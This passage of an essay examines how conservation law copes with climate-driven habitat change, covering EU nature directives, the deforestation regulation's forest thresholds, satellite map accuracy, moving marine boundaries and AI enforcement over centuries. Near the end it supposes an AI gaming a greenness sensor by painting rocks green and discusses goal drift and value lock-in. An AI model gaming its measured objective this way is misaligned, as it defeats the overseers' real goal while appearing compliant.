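| A protected species or habitat settles in a new area | Expand a site, move its boundary or create a new site | The new area helps to keep the network coherent |
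| A habitat disappears from a site for good | Stop protecting it there, move the boundary or remove the site | The country did all it could, and the land has no other value to the network |

This is much more flexible than the pine statute. An enforcer could accept oaks on the plateau, protect the young pines 150 kilometres north and stop reporting a breach every year. The Commission also wants countries to make up elsewhere for any losses where possible, for example by creating saltmarsh on another part of the coast.

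Under the guidance, a country shouldn't lower its objectives for a migratory bird just because a model predicts that a site will become unsuitable. It must continue its conservation measures as long as there is a reasonable prospect of success, and it should also continue them if the evidence is uncertain. An AI could apply this by continuing protection by default until someone produces the evidence for change. That seems wise, given how poorly models have predicted range shifts on land.

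The conditions for removing a site are the strictest. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a company that owned protected land near Milan's Malpensa airport argued that the airport's expansion had degraded the land so badly that its protection should end. The court ruled that damage alone isn't enough. A country that failed to protect a site must try to repair the damage and can't use its own failure as a reason to remove the site. Under this rule, a rancher couldn't end a grassland's protection by overgrazing it.

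The Commission adds that a site can't lose its status just because the original habitat has gone. The country must also consider whether other protected species and habitats could colonise the land. So a developer could no longer argue that the pine plateau had nothing left to protect merely because the last pine had died.

The principle about forests covers the replacement of one listed forest type by another and allows temporary stages of native trees such as birch, but it doesn't settle what a country must do if a lasting forest of unlisted or non-native trees takes over. The country would presumably have to resist the change or show that it was unavoidable. The guidance also relies on "robust scientific evidence" without setting a numerical threshold for it. The guidance isn't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the directives.

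Lawyers also disagree about what kind of duty the directive imposes. *Restore Now, Destroy Later?* (Hildt, 2025), an analysis for the environmental law group ClientEarth, classes the duty to prevent deterioration in Natura 2000 sites as an obligation of result, under which even a risk of deterioration can put a country in breach. Under the Commission's 2026 guidance, countries are responsible for taking appropriate and proportionate measures, but not for changes that those measures couldn't prevent. Hildt's reading gives stronger protection as long as the result is possible. Once it's impossible, an AI applying that reading would either report breaches forever or try increasingly extreme ways to save the spruces. The Commission's reading avoids this, but it requires the enforcer to judge what counts as a reasonable effort.

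### The excuse for climate change

The EU's Nature Restoration Regulation of 2024 requires countries to restore damaged habitats and then take measures to prevent them from significantly deteriorating again. It explicitly excuses countries for "unavoidable habitat transformations which are directly caused by climate change" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)304*, 2024).

Inside a Natura 2000 site, a country's failure to meet its duty is "justified" if such a transformation is the reason, but the stricter Habitats Directive continues to apply alongside the regulation. Outside these sites, the duty "shall not apply" to deterioration caused by such a transformation. Hildt thinks this wording may free a country from taking any measures against that deterioration, although it would still have to address every other cause of damage on the same land.

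Hildt argues that the country must prove that the transformation was entirely due to climate change and that reasonable steps couldn't have prevented or reduced it. If a plantation of a single tree species had made the area more vulnerable, the country would lose the excuse, because it could have done something about the plantation. Hildt also suggests that a country that breaks its own legal commitments to cut emissions shouldn't be able to use the excuse.

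Suppose a drought kills 60% of the trees in a wood where farmers have drained the surrounding land. In a similar wood with undrained surroundings, it kills 20%. The comparison suggests that climate alone explains 20 percentage points and that drainage explains the other 40. An enforcer could then read "directly caused by climate change" in three ways:

- On a loose reading, the drought killed the trees, so the country has an excuse for all 60 points.
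- On a proportional reading, the country has an excuse for 20 points and must answer for 40.
- On Hildt's strict reading, the deterioration had a second cause that the country could have addressed, so it has no excuse for that deterioration.

The loose reading could make the rule ineffective, because within a few decades climate change will have contributed to almost every decline in a European forest or wetland, and any country could cite it as an excuse. Under the strict reading, countries could hardly ever use the excuse, because almost every European habitat also has some local damage. The proportional reading seems fairest, but it needs a comparable undrained wood or a model that everyone trusts. Courts might also find it hard to apply if the causes multiply each other's effects, as heat and drainage probably do.

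The word "unavoidable" raises the same problem as "irreversible" did for novel ecosystems, because an AI with a large fleet of robots could prevent far more than a government can. If the word means physically impossible to avoid, such an AI would have to irrigate large parts of Europe. The Commission's guidance on the directives avoids this by reading the word as "unavoidable by reasonable measures". The drafters of a permanent rule would then need to specify how to judge what is reasonable when labour is nearly free.

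Countries may also be able to use the excuse without much scrutiny. They have to submit national restoration plans, but Hildt notes that the standard form has only an optional space for climate-driven transformations. Nobody might examine a claim until the habitat has changed, and by then the evidence about drainage or grazing may be gone. An enforcing AI could do better by recording the condition of every site in advance and rejecting claims that have no such record.

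Hildt's main reassurance is that the regulation still requires countries to raise the share of each habitat in good condition to at least 90% and reach a "favourable reference area", roughly the smallest area the habitat needs to survive in the long term. The excuse doesn't suspend that target, so a country that used it too freely would probably miss the target.

This backstop may be weaker than it looks. Under the Commission's guidance on the directives, a country's reference value for a habitat can fall to zero if the habitat's range moves out of the country. If governments applied the same reasoning to the restoration targets, a country could excuse the loss of a habitat, lower its target area, and comply with the law even though none of the habitat was left. That might be right if the habitat had moved to another country, but it would be a serious failure if people had drained it and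 then blamed the climate. Telling these cases apart would depend entirely on the quality of the evidence about the cause.

### The 2026 stress test

All these safeguards depend on the directives staying in force. In December 2025, the Commission announced a "stress test" of the Birds and Habitats Directives. The Brussels Times' *EU nature protection laws face stress test amid drive for simplification* (2026) reports that the test will assess whether the laws meet their objectives cost-efficiently and where countries could reduce paperwork. According to the European Committee of the Regions, the topics include how projects that affect Natura 2000 sites are assessed and how the lists of species and habitats are updated. The updating procedures matter a great deal in a warming climate, because a habitat type that isn't listed gets no protection in its own right.

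Conservation groups argued in April 2026 that the new guidance had already shown the laws to be flexible enough. In *Stress Test of the Birds and Habitats Directives risks weakening nature protection* (2026), BirdLife Europe and Central Asia, the European Environmental Bureau, ClientEarth and WWF EU call for better funding and enforcement instead of revision, and note that the Commission's evaluation found the directives "fit for purpose" in 2016. They would accept a narrow change to the updating procedure if a scientific body had to give an opinion first. Scientists made similar recommendations in Garzoli's *Safeguarding Europe's Biodiversity Legislation*, a review of the evidence. Garzoli expects better data, monitoring and connections between habitats to make the directives more effective and legally certain.

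The Commission consulted interest groups on the preliminary findings in September, and on 4 November it put a review of the directives in its programme for 2027. *EU Commission threatens to dismantle EU nature laws despite opposition*, by ClientEarth, which is a party to the dispute, reports that the preliminary results had called for proper implementation rather than revision, and that 1.25 million people had signed a petition against revising the laws. Spain and four other countries asked the Commission to finish the evaluation before proposing changes, according to M.G. (2026), in *España y otros cuatro países piden a Bruselas que no debilite las*.

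Other legislation could weaken protection sooner. Duggan (2026) warns in *New proposed EU law will gut the protections for birds*, a BirdWatch Ireland campaign article, that a separate regulation to speed up environmental assessments would make it easier to kill birds and could fast-track data centres. Johansson (2026) reports in *EU-parlamentet röstade för uppluckring av naturskyddet* that the European Parliament voted on 25 November for a proposal to loosen the EU's nature laws, after the conservative EPP group abandoned a compromise.

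In a single year, the Commission explained how the existing text could cope with climate change and then opened the way to revising it, mostly in the name of simplification. Someone has to be able to add new habitat types, but a revision procedure that lets people update a list of habitats can also let them weaken the duties attached to it. A permanent rule could separate these powers. Scientists could add a habitat type fairly easily, while changing the ban on destruction would require a process like New York's, with approval by two successive legislatures and a popular vote.

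### Resist, accept or direct

When a law permits several responses to a change, managers also need to choose among them. The US National Park Service and its partners developed the resist–accept–direct framework for this purpose. It mainly requires managers to state whether they will resist a change, accept it or steer it, without prescribing which. They can choose differently for neighbouring places or change course later.

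Several options coexist at Blackwater National Wildlife Refuge in Maryland, where rising water is drowning tidal marshes. Workers have resisted the change in one area by pumping sediment onto the marsh to raise it. Elsewhere the marsh will be lost to rising water. Conservationists have also identified higher land where new marsh could form, and have tried to direct the change by protecting that land and easing the transition. A rule that required the marsh to stay inside its old outline would permit only the sediment pumping.

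A 2025 review found that managers of protected areas rarely direct change, though doing so seems attractive when resisting is hopeless and accepting would mean losing something valuable. This is unsurprising given the laws: the Wilderness Act discourages intervention, the Ramsar Convention measures change from the date of listing, and until recently the Fish and Wildlife Service mostly had to keep experimental populations within their historical range. If a manager directs a change and it fails, the manager has caused the damage, but a manager who fails to resist a change can at least claim to have followed the law.

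Caution is also justified, as the red squirrels in Newfoundland showed. But over time, a rule that makes directing change very difficult will tend to produce hopeless resistance followed by acceptance. An AI that can keep enforcing the rule indefinitely might never move past resistance. The drafters could require each site's managers to name their chosen response and the evidence that would make them change it, such as ten years without new pine seedlings. The AI could check that evidence and tell the managers when it was time to choose again.

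### Ecological health as the goal

Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, has argued in law review articles since 2010 that American conservation law is committed both to keeping nature as it was and to keeping people from interfering with it. Climate change increasingly makes it impossible to do both. Camacho would have legislators make ecological health the main goal instead, and use history to learn what a healthy ecosystem needs. Managers could then move a species, accept a newly arrived one or plant sequoias without having to show that the result was historical or untouched.

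The argument fits most of the cases in this section. The people who wanted to replant the sequoias and those who sued both had to argue about what was natural. It might have been more useful to ask what condition the groves would be in a century later under each plan. "Health" would also remain meaningful after species moved, unlike a list from 2030.

The objection to a legal standard of ecosystem "health" is that nobody can enforce it until someone defines it. Congress adopted a version of this standard in 1997, when it told the Fish and Wildlife Service to maintain the "biological integrity, diversity, and environmental health" of national wildlife refuges. The Service had to define these words to apply them, and its 2001 policy defined both integrity and environmental health by comparison with historic conditions, so the standard still depended on historical fidelity.

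Courts also have difficulty holding an agency to a broad goal. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued to make the Bureau of Land Management do more about off-road vehicles on land that Congress might later designate as wilderness. The bureau had a duty not to impair the land's suitability for designation. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to order it to act, because the law set a goal and left the agency to decide how to reach it. A judge could order a discrete action that the law required, but couldn't supervise the agency's general performance.

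An AI might supervise general performance better than a judge, since it could monitor every hectare continuously, but it would still need criteria to check. Drafters could divide ecosystem health into measurable parts such as soil depth, seedling survival and the number of native insect species, each with a limit like those for Australian wetlands. Each limit would need a baseline and someone to revise it. A single health score would be worse, for the same reason that Red List assessors avoid one.

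Camacho's goal is therefore more useful as an instruction to the people who revise a rule than as the rule itself. Trustees could use it to decide whether the plateau should become oak forest or grassland. But if a company asked to log a tenth of the oaks and promised the forest would stay healthy, the enforcer would be better off with a plain ban on logging.

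## How definitions perform when computers apply them

Even a simple ban on logging requires an enforcer to recognise a forest and notice when part of it has gone. An AI enforcer would do both using data such as satellite images. Computers already apply environmental definitions this way to fishing grounds, farm imports and factory permits, but people still decide how to act on the results and can catch some of the mistakes.

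### Boundaries that follow the water

A moving boundary is the limit of a protected area, recalculated from current data rather than fixed on a map. The idea is most developed at sea, where many animals follow water of a particular temperature.

Australia began using such boundaries in 2003 to protect southern bluefin tuna, an overfished species with strict catch quotas. Boats off the east coast that fish for other species with long lines of baited hooks also catch bluefin. The zones that keep them apart take four steps:

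1. Researchers fit bluefin with electronic tags that record the depth and temperature of the water the fish use.
2. Satellites measure the temperature of the sea surface, and an ocean model estimates the temperature further down.
3. A computer compares the water in each map cell with the tag records and calculates how likely bluefin are to be there.
4. Fisheries managers draw a core zone, where bluefin are most likely, and a buffer zone, where they are less likely.

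Managers repeated the last three steps during the season, and boats without enough bluefin quota had to stay out of the core zone. Alistair Hobday and colleagues reported in 2011 that a seasonal climate model could forecast the zones with some skill a few months ahead, which would give crews time to plan. That skill doesn't show how many bluefin the zones saved, because nobody could observe the same season without the zones.

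TurtleWatch, a map from the US oceans agency NOAA, is simpler and only advisory. It helps boats near Hawaii avoid loggerhead turtles. Researchers compared turtle tracks and catch records with sea temperatures, and advised crews to set shallow fishing lines only where the surface was warmer than 18.5°C. A computer draws this boundary from satellite temperature measurements. Evan Howell and colleagues found that in the first three months of 2007, the fleet moved north of the boundary, into the water it was supposed to avoid, but caught turtles at a lower rate than in the two previous years. The boundary was therefore a poor guide to the risk that season.

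EcoCast covers boats that catch swordfish with drifting nets off California. Its models learn from animal tracks and from observers' records of catches. Each day they use ocean conditions to estimate how suitable every map cell is for swordfish and for three animals that get caught in the nets: leatherback turtles, blue sharks and California sea lions. Managers give each species a weight, positive for swordfish and negative for the others, and the computer adds up the results:

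score = sum over all species of (weight × predicted suitability)

In a simplified example with invented numbers, swordfish have a weight of +1 and leatherbacks a weight of −3. One cell has a suitability of 0.6 for swordfish and 0.1 for leatherbacks, so its score is 0.6 − (3 × 0.1) = 0.3, and crews can fish there. A second cell scores 0.7 − (3 × 0.4) = −0.5, so crews should avoid it. If managers changed the leatherback weight to −1, the second cell would score 0.3, and crews could fish there too. The boundary can move every day with the ocean data, but it also depends on how heavily people decide to weight turtles against swordfish.

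Elliott Hazen and colleagues estimated in 2018 that closures based on EcoCast could be two to ten times smaller than the existing seasonal closure and still protect the endangered species adequately. The estimate is promising, but it comes from a model, and nobody had yet enforced those closures on a fleet.

### Mobile protected areas and their critics

Sara Maxwell and co-authors proposed in *Science* that protected areas in international waters have moving boundaries. Scientific American's *To Conserve Marine Species, Make Protected Areas Mobile* reports that these mobile areas would supplement fixed reserves. For example, a protected corridor could follow migrating animals from one reserve to the next, while ships received its current boundary in real time.

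John Bruno, a marine ecologist who supports reserves with moving boundaries, told Scientific American that even stationary reserves are often hard to enforce, and that monitoring would probably be the biggest challenge on the high seas. A moving boundary can also be unfair. A crew could set a net legally in the morning and find it inside the protected area by night, so the rule would have to specify which day's map applied.

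Model error is also more serious for a mobile area than for a fixed one. A fixed reserve protects whatever is inside it, even if its planners misunderstood the turtles. If the model behind a mobile area is wrong, the rule closes water that has no turtles and leaves the turtles unprotected somewhere else. That is a good reason to keep the fixed reserves.

Bruno also objects that a boundary can follow one species but not a whole community, because the species in a community won't all move together. The drafters would have to choose which species the boundary should follow.

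On land, people can also act before the boundary reaches them. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that landowners in North Carolina were more likely to cut their pines, and cut them younger, when endangered red-cockaded woodpeckers lived nearby. Once the birds moved in, federal law would have restricted logging. If an enforcing AI published a forecast that protection would reach a farm in 2060, the farmer would have decades to clear the trees first.

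At a climate velocity of 3 km a year, a boundary that followed winters as cold as those of 2030 would also cross the pine plateau in under seven years. It would leave the old pines unprotected while they were still alive and move on through villages and fields. The drafters could let the AI propose new land but require people to approve any removal. This would keep the old trees safe, but the protected area could only grow unless people agreed to shrink it.

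### A forest in three numbers

The European Union's deforestation law uses a definition that is meant to be easy to check. The law restricts the sale of cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood products that come from recently cleared land. Land counts as forest if it meets three thresholds:

- it covers more than 0.5 hectares;
- its trees are taller than 5 metres;
- their canopy covers more than 10% of the ground.

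Land also counts as forest if its trees could reach those thresholds where they stand. Farmland and towns don't count, however many trees they have. Deforestation means converting forest to agricultural use after 31 December 2020, "whether human-induced or not".

This definition would have worked quite well on the pine plateau. It names no species, so the change from pines to oaks wouldn't matter. A fire wouldn't count as deforestation if the trees could grow back, but turning the burnt land into pasture would. An enforcer wouldn't have to work out how much of the loss came from drought and how much from drainage. The rule's requirements are less clear if warming permanently turns a forest into grassland and a farmer starts grazing it 50 years later.

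The thresholds leave out a lot of wild land. Much of Brazil's Cerrado is savanna, where trees are too short or too sparse to count as forest. According to SEI's *EU urged to widen deforestation law*, the supply-chain project Trase found that 82% of the native vegetation converted to farmland there in 2015–2020 would have fallen outside the draft law. Mongabay's *EU's anti-deforestation bill leaves out critical ecosystems, study shows* (2022) reports that the draft also left out native vegetation in the Chaco, a mosaic of forest, savanna and grassland further south.

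The final law kept these thresholds. It also defines "other wooded land", which includes places with 5% to 10% tree canopy and enough shrubs. Clearing this land for farming counts as neither deforestation nor forest degradation. *Why the new EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR) should include an additional billion*, by the campaign group Mighty Earth, puts the area of other wooded land at 977 million hectares, equal to about a quarter of the world's forest area. SEI warns that protecting only forest could push farmers onto the unprotected land.

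As of early December 2026, the law's main duties don't yet apply. The EU has postponed them twice, most recently by a year, as the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments in the implementation* explains. Large and medium-sized companies must comply from 30 December 2026, and most micro and small ones from 30 June 2027. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave the December date at the end of October. The 2020 cut-off is almost six years old, and no company has yet had to prove that it complied.

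### How accurate the official forest map is

The Commission's research centre mapped the world's forests as they were in 2020, in cells 10 metres across, to help companies check their suppliers. Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026, *GFC2020*) built the second version from 35 existing datasets. They combined maps of tree cover, then removed areas where the trees were too short or belonged to farms or towns. To test the map, experts examined 21,752 sample sites on detailed images.

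| Measure | World | Lowest region | Highest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 91.5% | 88.6% (South America) | 94.9% (Asia) |
| Share of mapped forest that isn't forest | 18% | 12.5% (Asia) | 24.6% (Africa) |
| Share of real forest missing from the map | 8.2% | 2.6% (Russia) | 25% (Oceania) |

The map's overall accuracy is 91.5%, partly because deserts and cities are easy to classify. Mistakes are concentrated where a rule is most likely to matter. In the Cerrado, the map often fails to distinguish forest from other wooded land because it is hard to tell from space whether a tree is 4 or 6 metres tall. The map also labels as forest 31% of the area that other data identify as very probably rubber plantation. A farmer who planted rubber long before 2020 could therefore wrongly appear to have just cleared a forest.

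Bourgoin and colleagues accept that some such errors will happen and designed the map to prompt further checks. Overlap with mapped forest doesn't prove that a farm is in breach, and a farm outside mapped forest may still be in breach. The map is optional for companies and isn't legally binding. An enforcing AI that treated it as proof would make false accusations because of the map's errors.

The 2020 map also keeps changing, although its reference date is fixed. A third version is already available, and Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison*, report that it is more accurate. Google Earth Engine's *EC JRC global map of forest cover 2020, V3* notes that new data could lead to further revisions. Revising the map is good practice, but each revision may move some plots into or out of the official forest. A permanent rule would have to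 specify whether an owner can rely on an old version.

Map errors cause more trouble when an enforcer compares two maps to find losses. Suppose 1,000 plots stay forested from 2020 to 2030, and the map for each of those two years misses 8.2% of forest. If the errors are independent, about 75 plots will appear as forest on the first map but not on the second. If farmers clear 20 other plots in that decade, the false losses will far outnumber the real ones. An enforcer can avoid much of this error by comparing the original images instead, because a tree that looks too short in both years shows no apparent change.

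Some differences between maps come from different definitions of "forest" rather than mistakes. *Global forest dataset incongruence creates high uncertainties for conservation, climate, and development* (Castle, Newton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight widely used global maps. Only 26% of the land that at least one map classified as forest was classified as forest on all eight. The share was 50% in moist tropical broadleaf forest and 12% in dry tropical broadleaf forest, where trees are sparser.

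Castle and colleagues then converted the maps to the same resolution, which raised agreement only from 26% to 27%. When they also limited the comparison to the six maps that include sparse forest, agreement rose to 47%. This suggests that the choice of definition matters more than resolution, although the maps still disagreed on more than half of the area. The choice also affects policy, because estimates of how many people in India live in poverty near a forest ranged from 23 million to 252 million, depending on the map.

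### How far trained people agree

An accuracy figure depends on the people who supply the correct answers. For the official forest map, a second group of experts re-examined 4,000 of the sample sites, and the two groups agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a site was forest. If each group made mistakes equally often and independently, its error rate e would satisfy:

2 × e × (1 − e) = 1 − 0.928

This gives an error rate of about 3.7%, so even a perfect map would score only about 96% against the experts' answers. The experts probably make fewer errors on ordinary sites, because the 4,000 included every site that the first group had found difficult.

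Agreement can be far lower in the field, where ecologists have to distinguish many habitats and decide where each one ends. In a test that Andrew Cherrill and Colin McClean published in 1999, six ecologists separately mapped the same upland site in northern England with a standard British method. On average, any two of their maps matched across only about a quarter of the area. The site was difficult to map because moorland habitats blend into each other, and small differences in where the ecologists drew boundaries also counted as disagreements. Later studies in Wales and Norway found that mappers agreed more often when they used broader classes.

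Under a rule written at a fine level of the Global Ecosystem Typology, a change of surveyor could be misreported as half a moor changing from heath to bog. Using one AI to classify every survey in the same way would remove that kind of false change, but the AI would still have to use one ecologist's idea of where heath ends, or an average of several.

Satellite maps also tend to be less accurate when they have more classes. The European Space Agency's WorldCover map for 2021, made by machine learning, distinguishes 11 classes such as tree cover, grassland and cropland. Its overall accuracy is about 77%, compared with 91.5% for the two-class forest map. Newer AI systems will probably do better, but even these 11 classes are much broader than ecosystem types, since beech, oak and oil palm all count as tree cover.

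Enforcing the deforestation law requires a finer map that distinguishes primary, naturally regenerating and planted forests, because the law counts replacing a natural forest with a timber plantation as forest degradation. Bourgoin and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to map primary forest, which by definition has no clearly visible signs of human activity. The Commission published a preliminary map of forest types in December 2024. Six months later, NCASI (2025), a research body for the forest industry, complained that nobody had released information on its accuracy. In the report on the newer maps, Bourgoin and colleagues assess the accuracy of the forest map but only compare the forest-type map with other data.

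Better AI can't fully solve this, because its measured accuracy depends on how consistently people label the test sites. If experts disagree about a third of the habitats in a test, an AI could apply a sensible definition and still score poorly. The drafters would first have to settle on criteria, such as the share of heather above which a moor counts as heath, and accept that some good ecologists would have chosen a different number.

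### From a written rule to a program

Precise numbers still leave choices to whoever writes the program. In an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, 52 programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit, using exact figures for the limit and the car's speed. Their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide how far above the limit a driver could go, and whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds. One group worked from a detailed specification that had undergone legal review, and its results still varied, though less.

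A habitat rule would raise the same questions. If a company clears ten hectares over a month, many satellite images will show the felling, and the company might have committed one breach, one for each day or one for each tree. Drafters could settle this in a legally reviewed specification, which they would also need to test on difficult cases before the AI enforced it everywhere.

A program can also apply a threshold exactly and still miss most of the harm. In Wisconsin, cattle farms with at least 1,000 "animal units" generally may not spread liquid manure on fields in February and March, when it easily washes into rivers, or solid manure on frozen or snow-covered ground. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, tested an AI that detects manure in satellite images. The state regulator checked its detections in early 2023, and 82%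 of the spreading it confirmed fell outside the rule because it happened just before 1 February or the farm was too small.

The regulator therefore found the tool less useful than the environmental group did, although it worked about equally well for both. A more accurate detector wouldn't have made the tool equally useful to them. Greater accuracy could help people see that the rule needs a different threshold, but if the rule were permanent and nobody could revise it, that discovery would instead show people how to evade the rule.

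Language models can read rules that nobody has converted into code, but they can pick the wrong rule. *Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026) describes a system built to screen incidents at two Dutch coke plants, which bake coal for steelmaking. For each incident, the system combined the plant's notification with air measurements, weather data and residents' complaints. It then searched 42 permit conditions for the relevant ones, and a language model wrote a report on whether the incident might deserve investigation.

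Jurkevicius and Hsu tested the system on 74 incidents from March 2025. With one common search method, 58.1% of the reports cited a condition that applied only to the other plant. They labelled each condition with its plant and moved the other plant's conditions to the bottom of the search results, which reduced the figure to zero. The problem had had little effect on standard quality scores, because a report can quote the wrong condition accurately. An AI that enforced separate limits for thousands of reserves could similarly apply one marsh's limits to another.

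The recommendations were also somewhat unstable. With all the data, the system's verdict on whether the month needed a formal investigation was "Inconclusive". When the researchers removed the air measurements, it changed to "Yes" in two of three runs, so the system recommended an investigation more often when it had less evidence. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, and the models were older than the best now available. Jurkevicius and Hsu also had no record of which incidents the inspectors considered worth investigating. The study shows that such a system can assemble evidence for a person to review, but not whether its recommendations are right.

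### Small errors over 200 years

Suppose an enforcing AI checks an intact site once a year and wrongly flags it 1% of the time. If each year's error is independent, the chance that it never wrongly flags the site is:

(1 − yearly false-alarm rate)^years = 0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

At a false-alarm rate of 1% a year, an intact site has about a 13% chance of going 200 years without a false alarm, and would have two on average. Across 10,000 intact sites, there would be about 100 false alarms a year. If one site in 1,000 were actually breached each year and 90% of those breaches were caught, about 92% of all alarms would be false.

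The obvious remedy is to confirm an alarm before acting on it. In the table below, each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of catching a real breach. The third column assumes that all false alarms are independent, and the fourth assumes that a fifth of them have a cause that triggers every check at once.

| Checks that must agree | Chance of catching a real breach | No false flag in 200 years, independent errors | No false flag in 200 years, some shared errors |
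|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 13% | 13% |
| Both of two | 81% | 98% | 66% |
| All of three | 73% | 99.98% | 67% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 94% | 64% |

If the checks' errors are independent, requiring a second check to agree lowers the yearly false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But requiring every check to agree also misses more real breaches. Requiring any two of three to agree is a good compromise, because it catches more breaches than a single check and still prevents most false alarms.

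Shared errors limit this improvement. In the fourth column, something fools every check in 0.2% of years, and 0.998^200 is about 67%. That is the most that confirmation can achieve there, even with 100 checks. (The real share of common errors could be much larger than a fifth if all the checks use the same satellite, training data or software.)

Errors can also repeat at the same site from year to year. Suppose the AI misreads an unusual red soil as bare ground, and 1% of intact sites have that soil. It would still flag 1% of intact sites each year, but always the same ones, so checking again the next year wouldn't correct the error. Over 200 years, the owner of each red-soil site would have 200 false alarms, while owners of the other 99% would have none.

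Australia's Robodebt scheme used yearly tax records to estimate what welfare recipients had earned each fortnight, as if their income had been steady all year. Many of them had irregular work, so this shared error led the government to demand money that hundreds of thousands of people didn't owe. Running the calculation again would have produced the same false debts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the scheme as a case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control.

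Useful confirmation therefore has to come from a different kind of evidence. If a satellite detects missing trees, a person or a drone could look for stumps, which a drought wouldn't leave. The enforcer should also send people to a random sample of sites that it hasn't flagged, since otherwise nobody would learn which breaches it misses. But different kinds of evidence can't correct a bad definition. On the pine plateau in 2120, a satellite, a drone and a warden could all correctly measure a canopy loss of more than 5%, although nobody had cut down a tree.

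## Arguments about AI enforcing a definition for centuries

In 2120, a capable AI might realise, as a sensible warden would, that the drafters meant the 5% limit to apply to loggers, and exclude trees killed by drought from the count. For the rule to be permanent, the AI's successors must still make that exception in 2420 without having gradually begun to permit logging too.

### Keeping a goal intact

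In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that enforcement lasting centuries is technically possible. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They think people could use it to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They don't claim that anyone will, and they warn that locking in badly chosen values could be an existential catastrophe.

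Their argument starts with storage. Suppose each digital copy of the pine statute has a 0.1% chance of picking up an error in a given year, independently of the others, and a machine resets every copy each year to match the majority. A single copy has a 63% chance of an error within 1,000 years. With three copies, the chance that the majority goes wrong in that time is about 0.3%, and with seven it is about 1 in 30 million. A fire could destroy seven copies in one building, so they should be spread around the world.

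Readers may not know how to apply a text even if it survives intact. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, which records too little of its writers' thinking for anyone to determine their views on dilemmas that new technologies have created. They propose storing an AI mind along with the text. The AI could spend months with the members of the assembly in 2030, asking whether they would mind if oaks replaced the pines, or if the pines survived only 150 kilometres to the north. Engineers would then store that AI and start a fresh copy whenever a hard case arose.

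Finnveden and colleagues are confident that information can be stored reliably, but less certain that AI systems would keep their goals. Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. But a program that runs correctly can still reach a different conclusion after learning something new, and an AI enforcer has to keep learning about the land it protects. Engineers have come much closer to preserving the rule than to ensuring that an AI continues to apply it well.

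The estimate of millions of years also assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power that can watch anyone who might overthrow it. A world that set aside 99% of its land, as in *AI 2040*, might conceivably have such an institution already, but it would be a lot of power to create just to protect a single pine plateau.

### When the concepts are replaced

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines how a goal can go wrong when an agent changes its ontology, which is its model of what the world contains. The agent's goal refers to things in that model. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it becomes unclear what the goal requires, even though its wording hasn't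 changed.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal into the new model:

new value of a state = old value of φ(state)

φ converts each state in the new model into the old state, or mixture of old states, that best corresponds to it. A computer searches for the φ that gives the closest match between the two models' predictions of what each action leads to and what the agent will then observe.

In a small test, an agent believed it was in a corridor with four positions and wanted to stand at the right-hand end. It then learned the corridor had five positions. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent would still go to the right-hand end. The middle position of the new corridor corresponded about equally to the two inner positions of the old one.

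A different goal would have translated less neatly. If the agent had wanted the second position from the left, the same φ would give full value to the second of the five positions and about half value to the third. The ends are easier to translate because the agent can see when it has reached one, while the inner positions all look alike to it. Something similar may be true of habitat rules. A ban on roads would probably survive a change in ecological theory, but an order to protect "the intact community" might partly apply to things its drafters had never considered.

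De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for a limited class of models and needs too much computation for large ones, so nobody could use it to translate a statute. Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate the readings. For example, an AI ordered to keep a satellite's greenness reading high could paint rocks green.

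Such a change can affect a law. For example, Tansley introduced the word "ecosystem" in 1935, so no earlier law could have used it. If a country had followed Clements in 1920 and told a machine to protect "the climax formation of each region" forever, the machine would have had a reason to put out every fire, because fire can set a forest back from its climax.

After 1935, its operators might have wanted to update the goal to protect ecosystems, which include soil and water. Suppose a factory's fumes were making the soil more acidic but hadn't yet harmed any trees. If the operators looked for the closest match to "climax formation", they would probably protect only the living part of the ecosystem and allow the fumes. If they asked what the people of 1920 had cared about, they would probably forbid the fumes. Both translations are reasonable, and the operators couldn't tell from the stored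 1920 wording which is right.

There is little reason to think ecologists have settled on their final concepts. The Global Ecosystem Typology dates from 2022, and if an AI enforced a rule written in its terms until 2400, ecologists would probably replace the typology several times in that period.

### A fixed rule

Drafters could respond to these problems with a fixed rule, a stored purpose that a machine interprets, or a rule that only named procedures can change. The plateau in 2130 is a useful test of all three. Half its trees are oaks, some wardens want to pull them out, and a company wants to fell a stand of them to quarry the granite underneath.

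An AI that applied the 2030 statute literally would let the wardens remove the oaks. It would also struggle to refuse the quarry, because felling oaks doesn't reduce the area of pine forest. A fixed ban on mining and on clearing wild vegetation would work better in both cases. The result depends on whether the drafters foresaw this kind of change, and they have only one chance to write the statute.

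The way a rule is applied can change even if its wording is fixed. An AI has to decide what counts as "wild", just as programmers had to decide what counted as one speeding offence. The rule therefore still depends on an interpreter, possibly one that nobody deliberately designed or tested.

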